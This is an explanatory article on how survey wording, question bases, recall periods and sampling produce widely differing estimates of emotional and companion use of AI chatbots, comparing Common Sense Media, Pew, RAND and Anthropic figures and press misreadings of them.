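# How survey wording shapes estimates of emotional and companion use of chatbots

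## What counts as emotional or companion use, and how it is counted

People use AI chatbots mostly to look things up, write, and do schoolwork or office work. Some also talk to them about their feelings, and some treat them as company. Since 2025, polling organisations, universities and chatbot companies have published estimates of how common emotional and companion use is. These estimates are relevant to a debate among parents, campaigners and lawmakers about safeguards, especially for children.

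Estimates of emotional and companion use vary widely. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for the US non-profit Common Sense Media, found that 72% of US teenagers had used "AI companions". *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that 12% of US teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Anthropic researchers sorted records of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and classed 2.9% of the conversations as "affective", meaning that an emotional or psychological need lay behind them (*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*, 2025).

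All three figures could be roughly right because they count different things. The table lists them with a second figure from the Claude study and one each from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

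| Figure | Behaviour | Percentage of | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | Using "AI companions" | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | Ever, as of April–May 2025 | Robb and Mann |
| 37% | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | US AI users, 9 to 17 | Ever, as of March 2026 | Common Sense Media |
| 33% | Using AI for emotional purposes | UK survey participants | Past year | AI Security Institute |
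| 19.2% | Seeking advice or help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | US people aged 12 to 21 | Ever, as of November 2025 | RAND |
| 12% | Getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | Ever, as of September–October 2025 | McClain and colleagues |
| 10% | Using a chatbot for emotional support | US adults | Ever, as of February 2026 | Pew Research Center |
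| 2.9% | Affective conversation | Claude conversations | Sample from April 2025 | Anthropic |
| Under 0.5% | Companionship or roleplay | Claude conversations | Sample from April 2025 | Anthropic |

Writers often list such numbers together as if they measured the same thing. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) lists seven of them to show that the behaviour is widespread. The list runs from Anthropic's 2.9% of conversations to the 52% of US teenagers who regularly use AI for companionship. It also includes a 42% figure that covers teenagers who had an AI companion in the past year *or know someone who did*, so one teenager with a companion could add many friends to the count. Mixing these measures does little harm when the aim is to show that many people use chatbots this way, but the mixed list can't be used to estimate how many.

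### Product, purpose and relationship

Part of the trouble is that researchers draw the line around the behaviour in three different places.

One way to measure emotional or companion use is to count the people who use companion apps such as Replika or Character.AI, which are built for ongoing personal conversation with a character. This count is fairly easy to make, but it includes anyone who opened an app once as a joke and leaves out people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

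A count by purpose covers people who turn to any chatbot for comfort, or for advice about feelings, mental health or relationships. The Pew and RAND questions are both meant to measure this emotional-support use. Counting by purpose rather than by product can change the estimate a great deal. In the UK survey, 33% of participants had used AI for emotional purposes, but only 5% had used bots designed as friends or romantic partners, according to the GMX news report *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*.

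Under a definition based on relationship, companion use means treating a chatbot as a friend, a partner or regular company, regardless of which app someone uses or why. Such a relationship can develop through months of idle chat, even if the person never looked for support.

A 23-year-old engineering student in Germany, interviewed in *Digital Companionship* (2026) by Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, had moved to a new city, felt isolated and began confiding in ChatGPT, which he said helped him "with emotional issues like a counselor". A count of companion-app users would exclude him because ChatGPT is not a companion app, but a count based on purpose would clearly include him. In a count based on relationship, he is a borderline case. Manoli and colleagues would include him because they count counselling as companion use, along with friendship and intimacy. A questionnaire that offered only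 "friend" and "partner" would probably miss him.

The same disagreement appears in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI. A definition based on the product would count all of them as companion users. When they had to pick one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% picked companionship. When they described the relationship in their own words, 51.0% wrote of a friend, a companion, a romantic partner or something similar. The lower figure leaves out people who come mainly for entertainment and partly for company, because they could pick only one reason. Some of the "partners" in the higher figure may be characters in a story that the user is playing out. Even so, the share of companion users in this sample is 100%, 51% or 12%, depending on the definition.

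### Assistants as companions, companion apps as assistants

Defining companion use by product would distort estimates less if people used each product only for its intended purpose. Manoli and colleagues tested this by comparing 101 users of ChatGPT, whose maker markets it for a broad range of tasks, with 101 users of Replika, whose maker sells it as a companion. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Each ranked 16 roles the chatbot might play, with 16 points for the top role and 1 for the bottom.

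The top-ranked roles match how the two chatbots are marketed. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" first, with an average of 14.21, and Replika users ranked "friend" first, with 13.02. The lower rankings match the marketing less closely. "Advisor" came third among ChatGPT users and second among Replika users, who also gave "assistant" and "partner" the same average, 10.03. ChatGPT users ranked "therapist" (8.13) and "friend" (7.21) in the middle of the list and "partner" last, at 2.73.

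Rankings are weak evidence of what people do, because respondents have to rank every role, whether or not it applies. A middling score for "friend" may mean that some users see ChatGPT as a friend, or only that they found "pet" even less fitting.

The follow-up interviews, with 15 users of each chatbot, are more informative. Fourteen of the Replika users came mainly for companionship and emotional connection, and 13 of the ChatGPT users came mainly for productivity. But about half of the Replika users also gave it practical work. One woman had it help with her writing, and a man used it to improve his language skills. Another woman kept two Replikas, a "friend" for emotional connection and a "mentor" for her personal goals, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend. About a third of the ChatGPT users had gone from practical to emotional use. One father first asked ChatGPT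 for medical information after a doctor diagnosed his son with a chronic condition, and later confided in it and looked to it for emotional support. Many other ChatGPT users resisted using it this way, some because they feared becoming dependent.

The researchers conducted only thirty interviews, too few to estimate a percentage, and deliberately sought out heavy users, partly through social media groups for each chatbot. It is still unclear how common the overlap is among ordinary users. Among heavy users, it is common enough that the number of people with a companion app is a poor estimate of the number who use a chatbot for company.

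### How a respondent arrives at an answer

Most of the published figures rest on people's answers to survey questions. The standard account of how people produce those answers comes from the psychologist Roger Tourangeau, who set it out in the 1980s and developed it with Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000). A respondent has to understand the question, recall the relevant facts, form a judgement from them and then report it, and each step can introduce its own kind of error.

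Respondents first have to understand the question, which takes more than knowing the words. Norbert Schwarz, a social psychologist, argued in *Self-Reports: How the Questions Shape the Answers* (1999) that they treat a questionnaire much like a conversation, working out what the researcher must mean and taking hints from the answer options and neighbouring questions. A teenager who sees "emotional support or advice" listed with schoolwork and searching for information may decide that it means something serious, and leave out the evening she asked ChatGPT how to apologise to a friend. Misunderstanding can also raise an estimate. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers in the 72% survey may have confused AI companions with ordinary chatbots, although they had read a definition.

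Answers also depend on what respondents remember from the recall period, which is the span of time the question covers, such as ever, the past year or the past week. Few people keep count of their conversations. They can usually recall a rare and striking one, but they estimate frequent, forgettable ones from a general impression of their habits. If the period is long, they may also include events that happened before it began. Anthropic noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, which was not what the person had come for. Someone who remembers only why they started the conversation will not report the companionship.

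Questions that cover a longer period count more occasional users, even when respondents remember their use perfectly. Someone citing the AI Security Institute survey could give the share of respondents who had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year (33%), weekly (8%) or daily (4%).

In the judgement step, a person decides whether what they remember counts. Most of the people Manoli and colleagues interviewed said "please" and "thank you" to their chatbot and made small talk with it, for instance about how to spend an afternoon. The researchers could not classify this as either "assistant" or "companion" use, but a respondent to a yes-or-no question has to choose. The answer can be unclear even when the attachment is deep. One divorced man of 52 described himself as "married" to his Replika but also called their world "make-believe", so it is unclear whether he would tell a pollster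 that he has an AI partner.

Finally, respondents may edit their answers before giving them, under-reporting what seems embarrassing and over-reporting what seems respectable. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias. Of the young people who told RAND that they had used chatbots for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody else. That percentage does not measure under-reporting, since all of these people admitted the use to a survey. But it suggests that many regard the matter as private, and some who feel the same way may have answered "no".

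### Bases, samples and records

A percentage also depends on its base, the group from which it is calculated. A screening question, which decides who gets the later questions, often sets the base. For its 2026 study, Common Sense Media first asked 1,204 children how often, if ever, they used any type of AI. Only the 86% who used AI were asked what they used it for, and 37% of those had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32% of all the children surveyed, so a reader who takes the 37% for a share of all children overestimates how common this use is.

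Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. In a probability sample, every member of the population had a known chance of being invited, so researchers can generalise from a thousand or so people to a country and state a margin of error. McClain and colleagues reached their 1,458 teenagers through parents on a panel of this kind, Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, and report a margin of plus or minus 3.3 percentage points. That margin covers only chance differences between the sample and the population, so it would be the same even if half the teenagers had misread a question. Volunteers, like the ChatGPT and Replika users in *Digital Companionship*, can show what a behaviour looks like but not how common it is in the population.

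Usage records, or telemetry, are the data that a service or device logs as people use it. They do not depend on what people remember or will admit, but they usually count conversations rather than people. Anthropic drew its main sample of 4,459,238 conversations at random, starting on April 6, 2025, and the 2.9% is a share of conversations. The share of users who ever have such a conversation can be far higher. If 100 people each have 40 conversations in a month, and 30 of them devote one conversation to their feelings, the user share is 30% but the conversation share is 30 in 4,000, or 0.75%.

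Anthropic did no analysis by user, so nobody can convert its 2.9% into a number of people. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which does count people, reports that nearly 70% of its participants used ChatGPT as a companion by mid-2025. The two studies also cover different groups of people and different products, so the gap between 2.9% and 70% has more than one cause, but the change of unit alone could account for a good part of it.

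Wording also affects counts taken from chat records. Companies have millions of conversations to sort, so they use a classifier, usually a language model that reads each conversation and applies written instructions. These instructions play the same role as a survey question. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in roughly 6% of conversations, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Much of that was about careers, health and money. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes another way classifiers can go wrong. A model that must label every conversation will do so even when the text gives no basis for a label, so instructions without a "none of these" option can inflate the count of whatever the researcher is looking for.

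## Common Sense Media's 2025 survey: 72% of teenagers have used AI companions

The highest published estimate, 72%, comes from a survey of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran it for Common Sense Media from April 30 to May 14, 2025. NORC drew 719 of the teenagers from its own probability panel and 341 from an opt-in panel, a cheaper source that can add errors. It then weighted the answers to match US teenagers on age, sex, region, race and parents' education.

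Robb and Mann report a margin of error of plus or minus 4.2 percentage points, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 68% to 76%. Most US teenagers would have used an AI companion even at the low end of that range. The finding therefore depends much less on chance than on what the teenagers understood "AI companion" to mean and how much contact counted as use.

### The definition respondents read

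Every respondent saw a definition before the questions. It began by describing AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It then contrasted regular AI assistants, which mainly answer questions or do tasks, with companions, which are designed for conversations that feel "personal and meaningful". This part of the definition is fairly narrow, and most teenagers who read only these two sentences would probably think of a companion app.

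The survey then listed four examples of what people can do with a companion, which widen the category. The first was to chat about your day, your interests or "anything on your mind". That covers almost any conversation, so a teenager who had asked ChatGPT about a favourite band could reasonably say yes. The second was to talk through feelings or get a different perspective on something tough, which includes advice as well as comfort. The third, creating a digital companion with a chosen personality, fits companion apps best. The fourth was role-play with characters from shows, games or books, which many teenagers do for fun, without wanting company.

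The definition then gave Character.AI and Replika as its main examples, but respondents could also count sites like ChatGPT or Claude if they used them "as companions". Including these sites is reasonable because some people do confide in general-purpose chatbots. But this clause probably widens the category more than any other, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than use any companion app. It also defines a companion by how a person uses it, whereas the opening sentences define one by how a company designed it. Respondents therefore had to decide for themselves what counted as using ChatGPT as a companion.

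A final sentence narrowed the category again by stating that the survey was "NOT about" homework helpers, image generators, or voice assistants that just answer questions. This exclusion is hard to apply to ChatGPT, which many teenagers use for homework and which the definition had just listed as a possible companion. A teenager who read carefully would count only personal chats with ChatGPT, but one in a hurry might see the name and count all use of it, including homework.

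A later slide presentation of Robb and Mann's findings repeats the definition but omits the sentence about ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who saw only the slides would think that 72% of teenagers have used companion apps.

### Any answer but "never"

The researchers asked teenagers, "How often do you interact with AI companions?" rather than a yes-or-no question about whether they had ever used one. They included everyone who gave an answer other than "never" in the 72%, so a teenager who opened Character.AI once to see what it was counts as much as one who talks to a character several times a day.

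The other answers show that most of this use was lighter or more practical. All percentages in the table are shares of the full sample, including the 28% who had never used a companion.

| Answer | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|
| Interact with AI companions at all | 72% |
| A few times a month or more | 52% |
| Daily | 13% |
| Any social or relationship purpose | 33% |
| – Conversation or social practice | 18% |
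| – Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| – Role-playing or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| – As a friend or best friend | 9% |
| – Romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |
| "As a tool or program" | 46% |
| None of these | 33% |

By subtraction, 20% of teenagers had used a companion but did so less than a few times a month. More than half of the 72% chose no social purpose. The 12% who use companions for emotional or mental health support match the 12% that Pew Research Center found later that year with a different question. Much of the apparent conflict between the two surveys therefore comes from comparing Common Sense Media's broadest category with Pew's narrow one.

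The 46% who chose "as a tool or program" are not the share of teenagers who use companions only as tools. The question asked which answers describe "how you use or view AI companions", and a teenager can view a chatbot as a program while using it for comfort. Respondents could also pick several answers. A third of the sample chose "none of these", which leaves about 67% who could have chosen a social answer or the "tool" answer. Those answers add up to 79%, so at least 12% of teenagers must have chosen both.

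Users also gave up to three reasons each for using companions. Entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%) were the most common, followed by advice (18%) and having someone to talk to at any time (17%). Only 6% of users, or about 4% of all teenagers, said that a companion helped them feel less lonely.

Some of the differences between these results come from the form of the questions. Robb and Mann measured social skills practice three times. When users picked their reasons for using companions, 7% chose practice. When the whole sample described its use, 18% chose conversation or social practice, equal to about 25% of users. When users were asked which skills they had practised with a companion and then applied in real life, 39% named at least one. Although a reason differs slightly from a use, the last figure should be the lowest, because it covers only people who practised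 a skill and then applied it. It is the highest, probably because the question presupposed some practice and listed examples, such as starting conversations, apologising and standing up for oneself.

Estimates of emotional use vary in a similar way. A third of users had talked to a companion instead of a real person about something important or serious. That is about 24% of all teenagers, twice the share who chose "emotional or mental health support". Half of these users had done so only once or twice, and they may not have thought of a single conversation about a falling-out as mental health support.

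Robb and Mann found that 31% of teenagers rate conversations with AI companions as at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends. This finding should carry less weight than it has had, because they asked everyone, including the 28% of the sample who had never used a companion. Only 2% gave no answer, so about a quarter of the respondents were rating conversations they had never had.

### Whether teenagers counted ordinary chatbots

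Robb and Mann list as a limitation that some respondents may have counted general AI use, such as asking ChatGPT for homework help, despite the survey's definition. This would inflate the figures. They also warn that teenagers may under-report behaviour they see as a problem, which would lower the figures.

Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, raised the same doubt with Education Week. Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, reports that Robb called the scale of the result "eyepopping" and said that even if the numbers are somewhat inflated, "it's likely still a lot of kids".

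A later survey by Common Sense Media gives a rough check on how inflated the 72% figure might be. In March 2026, the organization found that 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 or 17 had tried an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini for any purpose, which is roughly 73% of all teenagers from 13 to 17. If 72% had already used an AI companion the year before, almost every teenager who had tried a chatbot must have used one as a companion. The comparison is loose, because the samples differ and a teenager who used only Character.AI might have answered "no" in 2026. Still, it seems much more likely that many of the 72% were counting fairly ordinary use of ChatGPT.

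Some of the excess may come from confusion, as Robb suspected, but some may come from correct answers, since chatting to ChatGPT about "anything on your mind" fits the very broad definition these teenagers saw. The survey can't separate the two because the researchers did not ask which products respondents had in mind. Robb and Mann recommend that future studies find this out.

Robb's reply is more convincing for the narrower results. A teenager who uses ChatGPT only for homework has little reason to choose "emotional or mental health support" or "as a friend". The 33% who reported some social purpose is therefore a safer estimate of companion use than the 72%, though it still includes role-play for fun.

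### How the press reworded the finding

Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), gave the 72% as the share who had used companions "at least once", but its interpretation went further than the data. The release called companion use "mainstream teen behavior", and the organisation's founder, James Steyer, described "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". In the survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent more time with the companions. Common Sense Media was also campaigning for a legal ban on these products for minors.

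News reports then changed the claim in small steps, the mildest of which was a change of tense. The Christian Post's *Advocate warns against teen use of AI companions* describes 72% of teenagers as "already using" companions. The Star's *Three-quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks* (2025) also uses the present tense in its headline, although the article itself has "have used". The present tense suggests a habit, but the 72% includes the 20% of teenagers who use companions less than a few times a month.

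Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) changes the meaning more, reporting that 72% of teenagers "say they use AI for companionship". The survey's category was a type of product or conversation, but Axios describes a motive. A 14-year-old who once role-played with a cartoon character as a joke has used an AI companion, but it would be odd to say he uses AI for companionship. The survey's closest measures of that motive are the 9% of teenagers who use a companion as a friend and the 6% of users who feel less lonely with one.

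Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), an NPR story, opens with seeking advice, flirting and deep conversations, then applies the 72% to "activities like these", implying that everyone who had used a companion had done something similar. Only 8% of teenagers had chosen romantic or flirtatious interactions. The Express Tribune's *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat* (2025) similarly attributes the whole 33% to friendship and romance, although that figure also covers role-play, emotional support and conversation practice. At most 17% of teenagers could have chosen friendship or romance.

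Other reports misstated the survey's definition. Futurism described the companions in the survey as tools with a persona, as opposed to a general-use chatbot like ChatGPT, but respondents could count ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) mentioned ChatGPT and Claude, but wrote that the researchers say people use these sites in the same way as companions. The survey mentioned such use only in its instructions about what to count, and the researchers did not measure how often it happened.

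Some accounts of the survey also applied percentages to the wrong group. Axios reported that 52% of users use companions at least a few times a month, but that figure is a share of all teenagers. Among users, the share is about 72%, so the error made regular use look rarer than it was. An editor's note shows that the story had first said "every day". Klein reports that about a third of teenage users find companions *more* satisfying than friends, but only 10% of the sample did, and another 21% found them about the same. Common Sense Media's own web page for Robb and Mann's report says that "a third of teens" choose AI over humans for serious conversations, but the report's figure is a third of *users*, or about a quarter of teenagers.

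### What Common Sense Media asked in 2026

The organisation surveyed children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for its first census of AI use, published in June. The polling firm SSRS recruited all the children from a probability panel, through their parents, and the margin of error was 3.8 percentage points. Before the survey, SSRS tested the questionnaire in interviews with six children and reworded some questions to make them clearer.

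This time the definition covered all of AI, describing it as a computer program that learns from a lot of information and can answer questions, create things and help with tasks. The examples included chatbots, search summaries, image generators, learning tools and writing assistants, but not companion apps, which were also missing from the five types of AI that children could say they had used. When the children named the AI tool they used most, no companion app came up often enough to get its own category in the results, although Claude got one with 1%. This is only weak evidence that companion apps are rare, because a child could use one regularly but use ChatGPT more often. One child wrote "ChatGPT is my friend", and a list of products would miss this kind of companion use even if it included companion apps.

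The broad definition affects the headline figure of 86% who use AI. Nesi, a psychologist who advised on the census, points out in *New data* that some of this use is purposeful and some is built into existing habits, such as the AI summaries in Google search.

The census has much more detail on emotional support. Children who used AI reported how often they used it for each of seven purposes, including "discussing your feelings or personal problems". Overall, 37% had done this at least once, with 5% doing it daily, 8% weekly, 10% monthly and 14% less than once a month. The share rose with age, from 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 to 39% of those aged 13 to 15 and 48% of those aged 16 and 17. When non-users are included, about 38% of all 13- to 17-year-olds had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI.

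A year earlier, the same organisation's figure for emotional or mental health support among teenagers of the same ages was only 12%. Some of the increase may be real, but the wording also changed in ways that would raise the figure, so these two surveys can't show how much of the threefold difference is growth. "Personal problems" covers more than "mental health support" and sounds less serious. The 2026 question was about any AI, while the earlier one was about AI companions. In 2025 respondents picked their uses from a list and could easily skip one that applied only slightly. In 2026 they had to give a frequency for every purpose, and even "less than once a month" counted.

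A question about preferences gave a far lower number. When asked whom they would turn to first about their feelings or personal problems, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% an AI chatbot. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or below out of 10, 16% chose the chatbot. Among AI users, 45% of children who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of those who were hardly ever lonely. For most of these children AI seems to be an extra source of support, but the few who would turn to it first are more often unhappy, a difference that the 37% figure alone doesn't show.

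In October the organisation published a second census, on media use in general. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 about their free time, including time with "generative AI tools such as chatbots and companions". *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that 65% of the children had used such tools in their free time. Among teenagers, 77% had used them and 47% did so at least weekly. Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot", and the institute suggests that many treat AI like a search engine or word processor.

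This category combines chatbots and companions, so a child who uses ChatGPT to plan a birthday party counts the same as one who has an AI girlfriend. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) left the word "companion" out of its headline, which is arguably more accurate. The 77% is not an update of the 72%, and the June census has no figure for companions, so it is still unknown whether companion use among US teenagers has risen or fallen since 2025.

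## Pew Research Center's surveys: 12% of teenagers and 10% of adults

A few months after Common Sense Media asked teenagers about AI companions, Pew Research Center asked teenagers a much narrower question: whether they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. 12% said they had. In February 2026 Pew asked adults almost the same question, and 10% said yes. Because the wording is so similar, comparing the two surveys is a fairly good way to see how this use varies with age.

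McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,458 teenagers and one parent of each online from September 25 to October 9, 2025. The margin of error is 3.3 points for both the teenagers' and the parents' answers.

### From chatbot users to all teenagers

Each teenager first reported how much they had heard about AI chatbots "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". The 5% who had heard nothing were not asked about using them. The rest answered a question that began "Do you ever use", and 67% of them said yes, or 64% of all teenagers.

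Pew asked only these 894 users the question that produced the 12% figure: "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" They saw eight purposes in random order and answered yes or no to each, so nobody could miss the emotional item by skimming a list.

| Purpose | Share of chatbot users | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 89% | 57% |
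| Get help with schoolwork | 85% | 54% |
| Fun or entertainment | 74% | 47% |
| Summarise an article, book or video | 65% | 42% |
| Create or edit images or videos | 59% | 38% |
| Get news | 30% | 19% |
| Casual conversation | 25% | 16% |
| Get emotional support or advice | 18% | 12% |

Because 64% of teenagers use chatbots, multiplying a share of users by 0.64 gives the share of all teenagers. For emotional support, 18% of users becomes 11.5% of all teenagers, which rounds to 12%, and for casual conversation 25% becomes 16%. A company planning safeguards for its teenage users would want the 18%, while a school planning for all its pupils would want the 12%. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 12% of all teenagers chose emotional support, which differs from Pew's 18% only because Pew's figure is a share of users.

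The screening question removed 36% of teenagers, some of whom may have belonged in the count. Its wording, "Do you ever use", is in the present tense, so a girl who confided in ChatGPT last winter and then deleted the app could truthfully answer no. She would then never see the later question, which asks about any time in the past. If one in twenty of the excluded teenagers had a similar history, the 12% estimate would rise by almost two points.

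Pew's 64% also adds to the doubts about Common Sense Media's 72%. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so the share of teenagers who use them should be no higher than the share who use chatbots, although some may have tried a companion and then stopped using chatbots altogether.

### What the emotional item includes

Pew did not define "get emotional support or advice", and the phrase can be read two ways. If "emotional" applies to both nouns, it covers comfort and advice about feelings. If it applies only to "support", asking which phone to buy also counts. Most teenagers probably read it the narrower way. Since 89% of users had searched for information with a chatbot, far more than 18% of them would surely have said yes if any advice counted.

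The narrow reading can also exclude too much. A boy who asks ChatGPT whether it is normal to feel tired all the time might think of that as searching for information.

The item also leaves out people who want company but have no particular problem to discuss. "Casual conversation" includes some of them, along with teenagers who were just swapping jokes with a chatbot, but Pew did not ask teenagers about friendship, romance or companionship. The published results also don't show how many said yes to both casual conversation and emotional support, so the share who had done at least one could be anywhere from 16%, if everyone who sought support also chatted casually, to 28%, if no one did both.

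The item has the advantage of covering any chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Teens & Technology (Teens Ages 13-17)* (2025) reports that 9% of teenagers in the same survey use Character.ai. Even if all of them had sought emotional support, about a quarter of the 12% would have to be teenagers who don't use Character.ai.

The biggest gap in the teenage survey is that it didn't ask how often teenagers use chatbots for emotional support, though it asked those who use them for schoolwork how much of their work they do that way. Pew found that 28% of teenagers use chatbots daily, but someone may use ChatGPT daily for homework and have mentioned their feelings to it once. In Common Sense Media's 2026 census, most of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI did so monthly or less, and much of the use behind Pew's 12% may be just as occasional.

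### Reaching teenagers through their parents

Ipsos, the polling company that ran the survey, could contact teenagers only through a parent. It invited 3,516 panel members, of whom 2,067 confirmed they had a child of the right age. In 449 of these households (22%), the parent did not consent to the teenager being contacted. In another 112, the teenager never started the questionnaire, and in 45 the teenager started but did not finish.

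Parental refusal could bias a sensitive item in either direction. Parents who refuse may be stricter about technology, and their children may therefore use chatbots less. They may also be protecting a child who is going through a hard time and is more likely than most to look for support. Pew weighted the sample to match US teenagers on characteristics such as age, sex, race, region and household income. This weighting can't correct for differences in household rules or mental health unless they correlate with those characteristics.

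Refusals by eligible parents could shift the estimate by a few points but are unlikely to change it drastically. For a rough calculation that ignores the weights, suppose 12% is right for the 78% of eligible households where the parent consented. If none of the teenagers in the other households had sought emotional support from a chatbot, the overall share would be about 9%. If they were twice as likely to have done so as teenagers in the consenting households, it would be about 15%. For the overall share to reach 30%, nearly all of them would need to have done so. Less is known about the 1,185 invited parents who never completed the screening, or about the many people who declined to join the panel.

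The parents who did consent may also have affected the answers. Only 18% of parents would be OK with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 58% would not, making it the only one of the eight purposes that a majority rejected. A teenager filling in the questionnaire at home, knowing that a parent had agreed to it and answered questions on the same subject, has an obvious reason to deny using a chatbot for emotional support and much less reason to deny using one to search for information.

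Differences between racial groups fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Among Black teenagers, 21% had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. Black parents were the most accepting: 27% would be OK with their teenager doing this, compared with 18% of Hispanic and 17% of White parents. Teenagers with more accepting parents may find it easier to admit this use, or they may do it more. The figure for Black teenagers is also imprecise, with a margin of error of up to 7.8 points, because it is based on 279 people.

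### Why parents can't answer for their children

Pew's results show that surveying only parents would be a poor substitute for surveying teenagers, although it would avoid the need for consent. When Pew asked parents whether, as far as they knew, their teenager ever used AI chatbots, 51% said yes, 18% said no and 28% were not sure. Another 4% had not heard of chatbots. Among the teenagers, 64% said they used one.

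This 13-point gap comes mainly from parents who don't know, rather than parents who wrongly say no. Parents said no only half as often as they would have if fully informed, since 36% of teenagers either did not use chatbots or had not heard of them. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* accurately reports in its headline that many parents "aren't aware".

Excluding the parents who were unsure doesn't make the estimate accurate, because 74% of the remaining parents said yes, compared with 64% of teenagers. Even if the two figures had matched, some parents could have overestimated their child's use while others underestimated it.

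The same parents' answers matched teenagers' more closely on social media than on chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Teens & Technology (Parents of Teens Ages 13-17)* (2026), 63% of parents said their teenager used TikTok, 58% Instagram and 51% Snapchat. The teenagers' own figures were four or five points higher, at 68%, 63% and 55%, and no more than 8% of parents were unsure about each app. Chatbots may be harder for parents to notice because a teenager can use one in a browser tab without posting anything or adding friends.

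Pew's 18% figure for parents is the share who would accept teenagers' emotional use of chatbots, not a measure of how many teenagers use them this way. Pew did not ask parents to guess whether their children do, and a parent who doesn't know whether a child uses ChatGPT can hardly know whether the child talks to it about feeling lonely.

### The adult survey

Between February 17 and 23, 2026, Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from its own probability panel, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of the panel members selected for the survey took part, but the response rate is only 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. The equivalent response rate for teenagers is 1.2%.

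Pew Research Center asked all the adults in its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) whether they ever use "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49% said yes. It then asked those users whether they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice", and 20% said yes, which is 10% of all adults.

The key phrase is the same as in the teenage survey, but the questions around it differ in several ways:

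- Pew asked teenagers "Have you *ever used*" chatbots for this purpose and adults "Do you *ever use*" them for it. A person who sought support once and would not do so again should say yes to the teenage version but might say no to the adult one.
- Adults saw the item in a group of four, with medical advice, diet and fitness information, and companionship. Teenagers saw it among items such as schoolwork and news. Adults may therefore have been more inclined to think of it as a health matter.
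- The examples for teenagers included Character.ai, which might have reminded some of them of personal conversations. The adult examples were all general-purpose chatbots.

Pew evidently thinks the change of tense could matter. When it switched its general question about chatbots from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use," it added a note to the chart comparing 2024 with 2026.

The next table compares the age groups. The emotional-support figures for adults come from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The adult figures in the last column are approximate because they come from dividing rounded percentages.

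| Age | Use chatbots | Emotional support or advice, share of everyone | Emotional support or advice, share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–17 | 64% | 12% | 18% |
| 18–29 | 66% | 20% | About 30% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 13% | About 21% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 4% | About 10% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 2% | About 9% |

Young adults are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, ahead of teenagers. The two groups are almost equally likely to use chatbots at all, so the gap comes from what they use them for. It is unlikely to be due to chance, even though only 723 adults under 30 took part. The difference in tense between the two questions doesn't explain it either, because the teenagers' question was more inclusive and still produced the lower figure.

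Other differences between the surveys might explain part of the gap. The adults answered more than four months later, when chatbot use was probably higher. They also had no parent who could refuse on their behalf or ask what they had written. If teenagers under-report this use more than young adults do, the real gap is smaller than eight points.

The decline among older adults is much more certain, because it comes from one question asked of one panel in the same week. It occurs because older people are less likely to use chatbots at all, and because those who do are less likely to use them for emotional support.

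Counting users of a companion app suggests a larger age gap than asking about emotional support. Teenagers are three times as likely as adults to use Character.ai (9% against 3%), but only slightly more likely than adults as a whole to seek emotional support from a chatbot (12% against 10%). Policymakers who relied only on companion-app figures could treat emotional use as mainly a teenage matter and overlook people in their twenties.

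The adult survey also included a question about companionship, which the teenage survey did not. Four percent of adults, and 7% of those under 30, said they use chatbots for companionship. Even among young adults, emotional support is nearly three times as common as companionship, at least when people have to apply the word "companionship" to themselves.

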